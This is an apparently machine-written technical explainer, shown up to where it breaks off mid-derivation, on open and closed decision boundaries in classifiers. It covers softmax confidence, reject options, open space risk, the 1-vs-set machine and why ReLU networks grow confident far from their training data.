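# Open and Closed Decision Boundaries: How Classifiers Accept or Reject Unfamiliar Inputs

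## How a classifier assigns labels, and what it does with an unfamiliar input

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or one of several diagnoses for a chest X-ray. Developers train it on examples whose labels they already know. The trained classifier gives each class a region in the space of possible inputs, and the edges of these regions are its decision boundaries. A boundary is open if its region extends without limit, so an input far from all the training data can still get a label. A boundary is closed if its region stays within a finite distance of the training data. When all the boundaries are closed, an input outside every region gets no label. The difference matters when an input belongs to no class on the list, and most classifiers in real use eventually receive such inputs.

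### From an input to a label

A classifier receives each input as a vector, a list of numbers. A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high becomes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each primary colour at each pixel, so every photograph of that size is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier is a function that takes such a point and returns one number per class, the class score (called a "logit" in the neural-network literature). The usual rule assigns the input to the class with the highest score.

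A classifier that picks the class with the highest score cannot answer "none of these". Among ten class scores, one is always the largest, even when the input comes from an unknown class, which was absent from the training data and first appears when the classifier is in use. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) explain in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* that an ordinary classifier mislabels every member of an unknown class because it always returns the most likely known class.

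Class scores have no fixed scale, and most neural-network classifiers convert them into positive numbers that add up to 1. The conversion is the softmax function. For class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the confidence in class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax turns class scores of 2, 1 and 0 into confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order never changes, so the winning label stays the same. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same three confidences, and so do −98, −99 and −100, because a constant added to every score cancels out of the softmax fraction. The confidences therefore measure how far one known class leads the others, but not whether all of them fit the input badly.

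The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs for which that class has the highest score. Since every input has a highest-scoring class (ties aside), the decision regions together fill the input space, including parts that contain no training examples.

### What training rewards

Training adjusts the function until it does well on the labelled examples. The usual yardstick is cross-entropy: for each example, minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. A confidence of 0.99 in the right answer costs 0.01, a confidence of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a confidence of 0.01 costs 4.6. Averaged over the source of the training data, the cost of a classifier $f$ is

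$$R(f) = \int p(x)\Big[-\sum_{k} p(k \mid x)\,\log f_k(x)\Big]\,dx,$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density of inputs at the point $x$, $p(k \mid x)$ is the share of class $k$ among inputs found there, and $f_k(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $k$. The minimum, by the derivation in *Machine Learning* (2025), lies at $f_k(x) = p(k \mid x)$. An ideal classifier outputs the true class proportions at every point.

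The factor $p(x)$ at the front weights each error by how often inputs occur at $x$, so errors on unfamiliar inputs add little or nothing to the total. Where $p(x)$ is zero, the bracket can take any value without changing the total, and the "true class proportions" are undefined. Where $p(x)$ is tiny but positive, an optimum exists in theory, but no realistic training set contains an example that would move the function towards it. In both cases, the classifier's behaviour depends on the mathematical form its developers chose and on chance details of the particular training run.

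*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane happens to have whatever feature separates cats from dogs, because its training gives it no reason to learn that an airplane looks like neither. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) trained networks to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles by minimising cross-entropy, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. On some random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that fix a run's starting point), the networks gave the digits highly confident labels.

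### Two classes in the plane

Real inputs have too many dimensions to draw, but a two-dimensional example can show nearly everything that goes wrong. It has two equally frequent classes, left and right, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Each is a round Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so its density at distance $r$ from its centre is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-r^2/2}$. The share of a class farther than $r$ from its centre is $e^{-r^2/2}$, or 61% beyond distance 1, 13.5% beyond distance 2 and 1.1% beyond distance 3.

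The best labelling rule in this example assigns each input to the class with the nearer centre. The decision boundary is the vertical line through the origin, so each decision region is a half-plane. The rule mislabels the 2.3% of inputs that fall on the wrong side of the line.

| Point | Distance to left centre | Distance to right centre | What a sensible system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | Label it "right" |
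| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | Decline to choose between "left" and "right" |
| (2, 50) | 50.2 | 50 | Reject it as belonging to neither class |
| (10, 0) | 12 | 8 | Reject it as belonging to neither class |

The point (0, 0) is not unusual, because more than one in eight members of each class lie farther from their own centre than it does.

Only about $10^{-543}$ of the right-hand class lies at least as far out as the point (2, 50). The disc of radius 10 around that point holds less than $10^{-347}$ of the probability, so anything the classifier does there has less than that weight in $R(f)$.

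The right-hand class has a known spread, and it produces a point as far out as (10, 0) roughly once in $10^{14}$ draws. The point could still reasonably be labelled "right", because it lies on the correct side of the line, farther over than any training example. If the horizontal axis measured weight and the class were "heavy parcels", a record-breaking parcel would still be heavy. A developer who believes that the class extends that far has to build this into the classifier, because the training data do not contain that information.

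### Two reasons to reject

A classifier should reject the point (0, 0) because two known classes fit it equally well, and (2, 50) because no known class fits it. The first is ambiguity rejection and the second is unfamiliarity rejection. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, but call the second type "novelty" rejection. Older work also calls it "distance" rejection.

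More training data does not help with (0, 0), because it would only make the estimate of even odds there more precise. Hendrickx and colleagues add another source of ambiguity, which occurs when the classifier's family of functions is too simple to follow the true boundary, such as straight lines when the boundary is a curve. More examples do not remove those errors either. Unfamiliar inputs, by contrast, can come from a broken sensor, someone trying to fool the classifier, changes in the world since the developers collected their data, or a training set that missed some situations.

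Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs also call for different next steps after the classifier refuses to assign a label. A doctor can use the two leading diagnoses as a shortlist for an ambiguous X-ray, but for an unfamiliar one the shortlist is misleading because the right diagnosis is not on it.

The most familiar way to let a classifier reject inputs, described in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), is to compare its highest class probability with a cut-off and reject any input that falls below it. Raising the cut-off reduces mistakes among the accepted inputs but rejects more inputs. This works well for ambiguous inputs, because a highest probability near one half does indicate ambiguity. It works for unfamiliar inputs only if they also get low probabilities. Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about which known label applies differs from uncertainty about whether any of them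 applies, so a system that substitutes one for the other rejects ordinary inputs that happen to be ambiguous and accepts unfamiliar ones that happen to get a confident label.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) proposes an alternative with four separate conditions for accepting a label. Two of them are support (the input lies where the class has training data) and uniqueness (the class explains the input better than its rivals do). A severe failure on any one condition is enough to count against the label. The point (0, 0) has support from both classes but fails on uniqueness. The point (2, 50) fails on support, and high uniqueness cannot make up for that.

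### Counting the errors

A system that can reject inputs computes a score for each one and compares it with a threshold. This score is separate from the class scores, though developers often derive it from them. Here, a higher score means a less familiar input, so the system rejects inputs that score above the threshold. A false acceptance gives a known label to an unknown input, and a false rejection turns a known input away. If 200 unknown and 1,000 known inputs arrive, and the system labels 60 of the unknown ones and rejects 50 of the known ones, the false acceptance rate is 30% and the false rejection rate is 5%. Raising the threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances.

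To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). As *In or Out?* (2023) explains, it equals the probability that a random unknown input has a higher score than a random known one, with ties counting half. Suppose three known inputs score 1, 2 and 3 and two unknown inputs score 2.5 and 4. The unknown input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

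A system with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a given threshold. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) took a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and treated low confidence as a sign that an image was unfamiliar. The AUROC, averaged over several sets of unknown images, was 0.893. When the threshold was set to reject 95% of the unknown images, the system also rejected 34.9% of the known ones.

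That last figure is an instance of the "error at 95%", which papers abbreviate as FPR95 or FPR@95, for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". It needs a warning, because authors compute it in two opposite directions:

- Fix the threshold so that 95% of *unknown* inputs are caught, and report the share of known inputs falsely rejected. Hendrycks and colleagues do this, and so does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error.
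- Fix the threshold so that 95% of *known* inputs are accepted, and report the share of unknown inputs falsely accepted. *In or Out?* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) define it this way.

Swapping which group counts as "positive" and reversing the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it can change the error at 95% (FPR95). Suppose the scores of known inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unknown inputs follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 0.91. Accepting 95% of the known inputs also accepts 25% of the unknown ones, while rejecting 95% of the unknown inputs also rejects 61% of the known ones. Both 25% and 61% are correct FPR95 values for the same system. An uninformative score gives an FPR95 of about 95% in either direction, rather than 50%.

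*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two calculations without saying so. The group a paper calls positive does not always show which calculation it uses. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, calls unknown inputs positive but fixes its 95% on the known ones. The only safe way to tell is to find the sentence that states what the 95% is a percentage of.

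### Names for the task

Several research communities study rejection under different names. The oldest is classification with a reject option, which has roots in work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, use that name only for systems that expect only known classes and reject low-confidence inputs, whereas Hendrickx and colleagues also use it for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Open set recognition requires both correct labels for known classes and rejection of unknown ones. Novelty detection involves deciding only whether an input is new, not which known class it belongs to. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat novelty detection as the extreme case of open set recognition, with a single known class.

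Out-of-distribution detection is the most common name in work on neural networks, and researchers disagree about how it differs from open set recognition. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regard the two as the same problem tested in different ways. Researchers in open set recognition usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while those in out-of-distribution detection take unknown inputs from other datasets. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, associate open set recognition with new classes and out-of-distribution detection with changes in how inputs look. The distinction matters in practice because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, therefore count such an image as known, so rejecting it is a false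 rejection. The names matter less for choosing a method. Wang and colleagues ran techniques from each field on the other's standard tests, and those that did well on one set tended to do well on the other.

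## What makes a boundary open or closed

A classifier's acceptance region is the set of all inputs to which it gives some known label. The boundary is closed if this region is bounded, meaning that there is a finite radius $R$ such that every accepted input lies within distance $R$ of the mean of the training data. The boundary is open if no such radius exists, in which case the classifier accepts inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Measuring from another point instead of the mean changes $R$, but not whether a finite $R$ exists.

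With several known classes, the acceptance region is the union of one region per class. This union is bounded exactly when every class's region is bounded, so a single unbounded region makes the whole boundary open. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) therefore bounds each class's region separately.

In the two-class example, the nearest-centre rule accepts every point in the plane. A developer can close the boundary by labelling only points within distance 3 of a centre. The acceptance region then consists of two overlapping discs, and the rule rejects (2, 50), (10, 0) and about 1% of known inputs. The ambiguous point (0, 0) still gets a label, because the distance limit rejects only points far from both centres.

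### Other meanings of the words

In topology, a set is closed if it contains all of its edge points and open if it contains none of them. A decision boundary, however, is closed if the accepted region is bounded and open if it is unbounded. The half-plane $x \ge 0$ is a topologically closed set, but a classifier that accepts it has an open boundary because the half-plane is unbounded. The disc of points strictly less than 3 from (2, 0) is a topologically open set because it excludes its rim, but a classifier that accepts exactly this disc has a closed boundary. In a finite-dimensional space, a set that is both topologically closed and bounded is called compact.

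"Closed-set" and "open-set" can also describe a test. A closed-set test contains only inputs from known classes, and an open-set test adds inputs from unknown ones. Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014), in *Multi-Class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, put the two kinds of test side by side on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Developers can run either test on any classifier, whatever the shape of its acceptance region. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, the paper that turned the subject into a formal problem, measure how open a test is:

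$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}},$$

where $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in the training data, $N_{\text{test}}$ the number in the test and $N_{\text{target}}$ the number that the system has to recognise. With 88 classes to recognise and the same 88 in the test, openness is 42% if the training data cover 30 classes and 82% if they cover 3. The formula counts classes and contains nothing about the classifier's boundary.

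A closed boundary also need not be tight. The usual standard for tightness is the minimum volume set, which Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, define as the smallest set that holds at least a chosen share of the probability. For one class in the two-class example, the minimum volume set for a 95% share is a disc with a radius of 2.45 and an area of 18.8. A disc of radius 100 is also closed, but has about 1,700 times the area.

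*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) tests the effect of a loose bound on a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of questions about single features. The method multiplies each answer by a factor that equals 1 while the feature stays within the range of the training data at that step, and falls to 0 over a margin as wide as the range itself. Switching this factor on in the same trained tree changed accuracy only from 82.00% to 81.99% across 30 datasets. On seven datasets with test inputs displaced away from the training data, it raised the AUROC from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 99%. According to the paper, this gives no assurance about new classes whose features fall inside the range.

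### Hard cases

A flat decision boundary between two classes gives each class a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane. A half-space is unbounded, however the plane is moved or tilted.

A decision boundary can form a closed curve and still be open. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) uses "closed" in its everyday sense, for a circular decision boundary as opposed to a straight one. A circle confines the class inside it, but if the class outside is also known, its label covers everything beyond the circle. Mendes Júnior and colleagues show this on artificial data with a ring-shaped class around two others. Their standard classifier enclosed both inner classes but gave the ring class an unbounded region.

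A slab is the space between two parallel planes. In two dimensions it is an infinitely long strip. In $d$ dimensions it has a finite width in one direction and no limit in the other $d-1$, so a classifier that accepts the inputs in a slab has an open boundary.

The same shape appears in a popular test for unfamiliar inputs that uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the training data vary most. The test projects a new input onto those directions, rebuilds it from the projection, and rejects it if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. A linear autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and rebuilds it using only weighted sums, learns the same projection if it is trained to minimise the squared difference between input and output.

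In the two-class example, the data as a whole have a variance of 5 horizontally (1 within each class, plus 4 from the gap between the centres) and 1 vertically, so the leading direction is the horizontal axis. Rebuilding a point $(x, y)$ from it gives $(x, 0)$, with an error of $|y|$. The test rejects (2, 50), where the error is 50, but accepts (10, 0) and even (1,000,000, 0), where the error is zero. With $k$ directions instead of one, the test accepts any point near a flat $k$-dimensional surface, however far along the surface the point lies. Closing the region requires a second limit on the distance between the projection and the mean of the data.

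Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so every colour photograph 32 pixels wide and high lies inside a cube in 3,072 dimensions. Every region inside the cube is bounded, so even a classifier that accepts all possible images has a closed boundary under the definition. Applying the classifier's formula to all lists of 3,072 real numbers, including those that no camera can produce, restores the distinction between open and closed. In practice, though, it is more useful to ask how much empty space inside the cube gets a label. The cube holds $256^{3072}$, or about $10^{7398}$, different images, and nearly all of them look like noise. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) discusses images inside the cube that no human would place in a given class but that networks assign to it with high confidence.

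### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues measure how much empty space a classifier accepts. For each class, they define a recognition function $f$ that equals 1 where the classifier assigns that class and 0 elsewhere. The ideal $f$ would minimise the expected error over all inputs, known and unknown, but calculating that error requires the joint distribution of inputs and classes, which is unknown. The usual substitute is to minimise the empirical risk, the error on the training data, but this leaves $f$ almost unconstrained far from those data.

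Scheirer and colleagues add one more piece of knowledge. Developers know where their training examples lie, and far from all of them they have no good basis for assigning any label. The authors therefore apply the principle of indifference, an old rule that gives alternatives equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Equal probability at every point of an infinite space cannot add up to 1, so they restrict the calculation to a large ball $S_o$ around the training examples and make the risk proportional to volume:

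$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

The numerator is the volume of open space $O$ that gets the label, and the denominator is the total volume that gets it. The 2013 paper describes open space only as the space far from known data. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, define it exactly as what remains of $S_o$ after removing a ball of radius $r$ around each training example.

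For the right-hand class in the two-class example, suppose everything within distance 3 of its centre counts as near, and let $S_o$ be a disc of radius 10 around the origin. The nearest-centre rule accepts the half of $S_o$ to the right of the vertical line, and 84% of that area is open space. A rule that accepts only a disc of radius 4 around the class centre has an open space risk of 44%.

The classifier that Scheirer and colleagues look for minimises both kinds of risk together:

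$$\min_{f}\;\; R_O(f) + \lambda\, R_E(f),$$

where $R_E$ is the empirical risk and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They also allow hard limits on either type of training error, for uses such as face verification where a system must not exceed a given rate of false acceptances.

Without restrictions on $f$, such as smoothness, a classifier can minimise the objective and still fail to generalise. For example, a function that accepts only a small ball around each training example has no open space risk and, if no counterexample falls inside a ball, no training error. But it would reject most new members of the class.

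### The 1-vs-set machine

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the plane that leaves the widest gap between them. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs. The dog side of the plane has no outer limit, so a raccoon that lands far beyond the dogs also gets the label "dog". Their 1-vs-set machine adds a second, parallel plane beyond the dogs and accepts only inputs that fall between the two.

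Training begins with an ordinary linear SVM, which gives every training example a score according to its distance from the plane. The algorithm puts the near plane at the SVM's boundary and the far plane at the highest-scoring member of the class. It then shifts each plane from one training score to the next for as long as this lowers the total risk. The risk of a slab of width $w$, for a class whose training examples span a width $w_+$, is

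$$\frac{w}{w_+} + \frac{w_+}{w} + \text{penalties for the space next to each plane}.$$

Widening the slab increases the first fraction and decreases the second. Their sum is smallest at $w = w_+$, where the slab is as wide as the training data. The penalties and the training errors then move the planes away from that position.

This formula replaces the ratio of volumes, but the justification for the change contains a slip. Scheirer and colleagues conclude that a slab's open space risk is zero because its share of a ball's volume shrinks to zero as the ball grows. But that share is measured against the volume of the whole ball, whereas their definition divides by the accepted volume. In the two-class example, a strip 6 wide centred on the right-hand class fills only 3.8% of a ball of radius 100 around the class centre, but 97.6% of the strip inside the ball is open space. With a radius of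 1,000, the figures are 0.4% and 99.8%. The second plane removes most of the volume that a half-space accepts, but the boundary stays open. Mendes Júnior and colleagues accordingly leave the 1-vs-set machine off their list of methods with a bounded region.

The machine still reduced errors when its developers tested it. They trained it on photographs from Caltech 256, which has 256 categories, and took the counterexamples for testing from ImageNet, a much larger collection. In the smaller of two set-ups, they trained it on 70 images of the class to recognise and 14 images from each of five other classes, then tested it on 30 images of that class and 435 from 87 other classes. They did this for each of the 88 classes, in five randomised rounds. In the larger set-up, with 212 classes, each test had 30 images of the class to recognise and 6,330 others.

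The evaluation used F-measure, which combines the share of accepted images that belong to the class with the share of the class's images that the system accepts. Accuracy would have been misleading, because a classifier that accepts one of 100 members and none of 100,000 others is 99.9% accurate. The 1-vs-set machines had significantly higher F-measures than other linear SVMs in all but one comparison. The two-class version also beat SVMs with curved boundaries in all but one comparison. At an openness of 82%, it made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than the ordinary linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than the curved one.

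A second experiment used photographs of 12 people to recognise and up to 82 impostors. The 1-vs-set machine and the linear SVM performed about equally well when only the 12 appeared, and the gap between them widened with more impostors. In both experiments the unknown inputs were ordinary photographs. The results therefore support using the second plane to reject everyday unknown objects and faces, but the experiments did not test arbitrary points far out between the planes.

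### Objections to the ratio

The ratio requires a finite volume to divide by, but a half-space has infinite volume, and so does the part of it far from the data. Restricting the ratio to the ball $S_o$ makes both volumes finite, but the result then depends on the ball's size. For the nearest-centre rule in the example above, enlarging the ball from radius 10 to radius 100 raises the risk from 84% to 99.8%, though the classifier has not changed. As the ball grows further, the risk approaches 100% for both the half-plane and the much smaller strip. An unbounded region can also have a finite volume. The region $|y| \le e^{-x}$ for $x \ge 0$ narrows so quickly that its total area is 2, so its open space risk need not approach 100%.

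The ratio also depends on how far from the centre a point can be and still count as near. The disc of radius 4 has a risk of 44% if the limit is 3, 75% if it is 2, and zero if it is 4. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, identifies the main obstacles to using the theory as defining open space and finding a form of the risk that a computer can handle. Geng and colleagues call the formula a qualitative description, because developers know nothing about the unknown classes during training. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) avoids choosing a radius by defining open space as everything outside the support of the training samples. Read literally, this definition makes the risk either total or zero. The support of a finite sample is the examples themselves, which have no volume, so every accepted region is entirely open space. If the support is instead that of a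 Gaussian class, it covers the whole space and leaves no open space.

Changing the units of a single feature also changes the risk. Suppose the only training example is at the origin, "near" means within distance 1, and the classifier accepts a square with sides of length 4. The risk is $1 - \pi/16$, or 80%. If the developer records the second feature in units half as large, its values double, the square becomes a 4 by 8 rectangle, and the risk rises to 90%. The principle of indifference has the same weakness. If probability is spread evenly over weights from 1 to 100 kilograms, 91% of it lies above 10 kilograms, but if it is spread evenly over the logarithm of weight, only half does. Boundedness is more robust than the ratio, because stretching or rotating the axes never makes a bounded region unbounded.

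Bendale and Boult prove in their 2014 paper that if a classifier has no open space risk after a linear transformation, even one that drops features, it also has none in the original space. But they warn that if the risk after the transformation is small and nonzero, the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of dropped dimensions. Their bound contains a factor of $2r_o$ for each dropped dimension, where $r_o$ is the radius of $S_o$. With $r_o = 10$ and five dropped dimensions, these factors multiply to 3.2 million.

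The most serious objection is to the assumption that unknown inputs are spread evenly over volume. A dog classifier in use is more likely to receive foxes and wolves than random noise, and these may occupy a small volume next to the dogs. A classifier with a low open space risk could accept most of them. Scheirer and colleagues defend the assumption as the weakest available, since any alternative would need extra information about the unknown classes, and they present the ratio as only one possible definition. The ratio gives a reason to prefer smaller regions, but it does not estimate the false acceptance rate.

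### Closed but almost empty

The ratio is most sensitive to small errors in the boundary when the data have many dimensions. The volume of a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $r^d$, so a radius 10% too large multiplies the volume by $1.1^d$. This factor is 1.21 in two dimensions, about 13,800 in 100 dimensions, and about $10^{127}$ in 3,072 dimensions. If the smaller ball were the right region in 100 dimensions, more than 99.99% of the accepted volume would be open space, even though the boundary is closed. To keep the volume within a factor of two of the right one in 100 dimensions, the radius must be correct to within 0.7%.

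Even when the distribution of a class is known exactly, the volume of the accepted region can change greatly with the threshold. For a round Gaussian class in 100 dimensions with standard deviation 1, the ball that holds half of the class has a radius of 9.97, and the ball that holds 95% has a radius of 11.15 and about 75,000 times the volume. In a space with this many dimensions, a developer who raises the threshold to reject fewer known inputs can therefore add far more volume than the region had before. Whether this does any harm depends on how many unknown inputs fall into the added volume.

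### Scores that fall with distance

A later paper, *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014), replaces the calculation of volumes with a condition on the score called compact abating probability. The estimated probability that an input belongs to a class must decrease ("abate") as the input moves away from the known data into open space. The classifier accepts an input only if this probability reaches a threshold.

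The acceptance region is bounded if the probability $p(x)$ never exceeds $g(\delta(x))$, where $\delta(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example and $g$ is a decreasing function that tends to zero. For any threshold $\tau$ above zero, $g$ falls below $\tau$ at some finite distance $r$, so every accepted input lies within $r$ of a training example. Since there are finitely many examples, the region fits inside a finite collection of balls. For example, if $g(\delta) = e^{-\delta}$ and $\tau = 0.05$, then $r$ is about 3.0.

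For a boundary to be closed, the score must fall to zero, or at least below the threshold, as inputs move away from the training data. A score of $0.5 + 0.5e^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the distance from the data, keeps decreasing but never drops below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.4 accepts the whole space. Some classifiers meet this condition by construction, while others, such as kernel machines with a negative bias, get a bounded region in a different way. Extreme-value methods, which model the edges of a distribution, can be used to set how quickly the score falls.

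Bendale and Boult extend the result to weighted sums of such scores with non-negative weights. If a sum of ten scores, with weights of at most 1, reaches $\tau$, at least one score must reach $\tau/10$, so the accepted inputs lie in a union of ten bounded regions. Bendale and Boult caution that a threshold strict enough to remove all open space risk may leave a classifier that hardly generalises beyond its training examples.

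The condition avoids infinite volumes and the arbitrary ball $S_o$, but developers still have to choose the features and units for measuring distance, how fast the score falls, and the threshold. It guarantees that the boundary is closed, but not that it is tight. Some common ways of rejecting inputs do not meet the condition. Bendale and Boult point out that neither rejecting inputs close to the plane of a linear SVM nor applying a threshold to a neural network's output controls open space risk.

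## Why a confidence threshold leaves the region open

The most common way to make a neural network reject inputs is to set a minimum, such as 0.95, for its highest softmax confidence. This needs no retraining or examples of unknown inputs, and *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) calls it a remarkably effective baseline. It is also the best possible rule when unknown inputs never occur.

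### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and a rejection costs $c$, somewhere between 0 and 0.5. At a point $x$, the most likely label is wrong with probability $1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$, so assigning it costs that much on average. Rejecting always costs $c$. The cheapest policy is therefore to reject exactly when

$$\max_k p(k \mid x) < 1 - c.$$

C. K. Chow described this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A rejection cost of 0.05 gives the threshold of 0.95. Developers who cannot set a rejection cost may instead set a maximum error rate among accepted inputs, or a minimum share of inputs to accept. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three goals lead to the same strategy, which is to accept inputs with an expected loss up to a cut-off.

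The proofs assume that one random process generates every input together with a label from the fixed list. The probabilities of the known classes then add up to 1 at every point, so a low maximum probability can only mean that the input could plausibly belong to several known classes. An unknown input violates this assumption. Its correct probability for every known class is zero, but softmax still returns probabilities that add up to 1.

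Chow's paper also derives the error rate from the rejection rate alone, and this derivation depends on the same premise. When a developer raises $c$ slightly, each newly accepted input has an error probability of about $c$, so the error rate rises by $c$ times the fall in the rejection rate. This calculation needs no labels. But accepting an unknown input is always an error, so the calculation understates the error rate when the stream contains unknown inputs.

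### The threshold in the two-class example

In the two-class example, the squared distances from a point $(x_1, x_2)$ to the two centres differ by $8x_1$. Half of that difference appears in the exponent, and the exact confidence in the right-hand class is

$$p(\text{right} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4x_1}}.$$

The second coordinate cancels out. The confidence exceeds 0.95 when $4|x_1|$ exceeds $\ln 19 = 2.94$, so the threshold rejects only the vertical strip where $x_1$ lies between about −0.74 and 0.74. This strip contains 10% of the known inputs, and rejecting them cuts the share of known inputs that get a wrong label from 2.3% to 0.3%. The point (0, 0), which has a confidence of 0.5, is in the strip.

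The point (2, 50) gets a confidence of 0.9997, the same as the centre of the right-hand class. The density of the right-hand class at (2, 50) is about $2 \times 10^{-544}$, and that of the left-hand class is about 3,000 times smaller. The confidence depends only on the ratio of the two densities, not on how small they are.

A stricter threshold does not close the acceptance region. To reject (2, 50), the developer has to raise the threshold above 0.9997, which widens the rejected strip to everything between −2 and 2 and rejects half of all known inputs. The system still accepts (3, 50). For any threshold below 1, the acceptance region consists of two half-planes, so the boundary is open. Mahdavi and Carvalho describe the same pattern in support vector machines, where confidence grows with distance from the separating plane.

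### The best rule when unknown inputs occur

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) models the inputs in use as a mixture of known and unknown ones, with Chow's setting as the special case in which the unknown share is zero. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the optimal rule for such a mixture. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of known and unknown inputs, $c_{\text{in}}$ the cost of rejecting a known input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an unknown one. The system should reject $x$ when

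$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\Big(1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

When $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, the density ratio drops out, leaving Chow's rule. In the two-class example, suppose the costs are $c_{\text{in}} = 0.05$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.1$, and unknown inputs are uniformly distributed over a disc of radius 100 around the origin. The rule rejects (0, 0) because of its ambiguity, which contributes 0.43 to the left-hand side. It rejects (2, 50), where the ambiguity is negligible, because the density ratio is above $10^{539}$. Directly above the centre of the right-hand class, rejection starts at a height of about 3.8.

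The confidence threshold can also fail on unknown inputs close to the training data. Suppose 97 out of 100 inputs at some point belong to an unknown class, 3 to the left-hand class and none to the right-hand class. A classifier trained only on the known classes learns the proportions among those, 3 to 0, and ideally gives "left" a confidence of 1. At a second point, where the two known classes are equally common and the unknown class never occurs, it gives each a confidence of 0.5. The threshold therefore accepts inputs at the first point, where 97% are unknown, and rejects them at the second, where none are. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no value of the threshold reproduces the optimal decisions.

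### ReLU networks become more confident with distance

The two-class example has a straight boundary, but a neural network's boundary can be far more complicated. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that for a large family of networks this extra complexity does not prevent high confidence far from the training data. In these networks, each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The theorem also covers networks with convolutions, average and max pooling, and connections that skip layers.

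For a given input, each hidden unit is either on (it passes its number through) or off (it outputs 0). As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a chain of weighted sums, which collapses into a single one. Each pattern of on and off units holds in a region with flat sides, called a polytope, and there are only finitely many patterns. Inside one polytope, the score of class $k$ is

$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

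with a fixed vector $v_k$ and a fixed number $a_k$.

Multiplying any input $x$ by a growing factor $\beta$ moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. A polytope is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a polytope and come back. Since there are finitely many polytopes, the ray can switch between them only finitely many times, and from some $\beta$ onwards the scaled input stays in a single polytope.

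Within that last polytope, every class score is a straight-line function of $\beta$, with slope $s_k = v_k \cdot x$. If class $m$ has the largest slope, its confidence is

$$p_m(\beta x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} e^{-\beta (s_m - s_k) + a_k - a_m}}.$$

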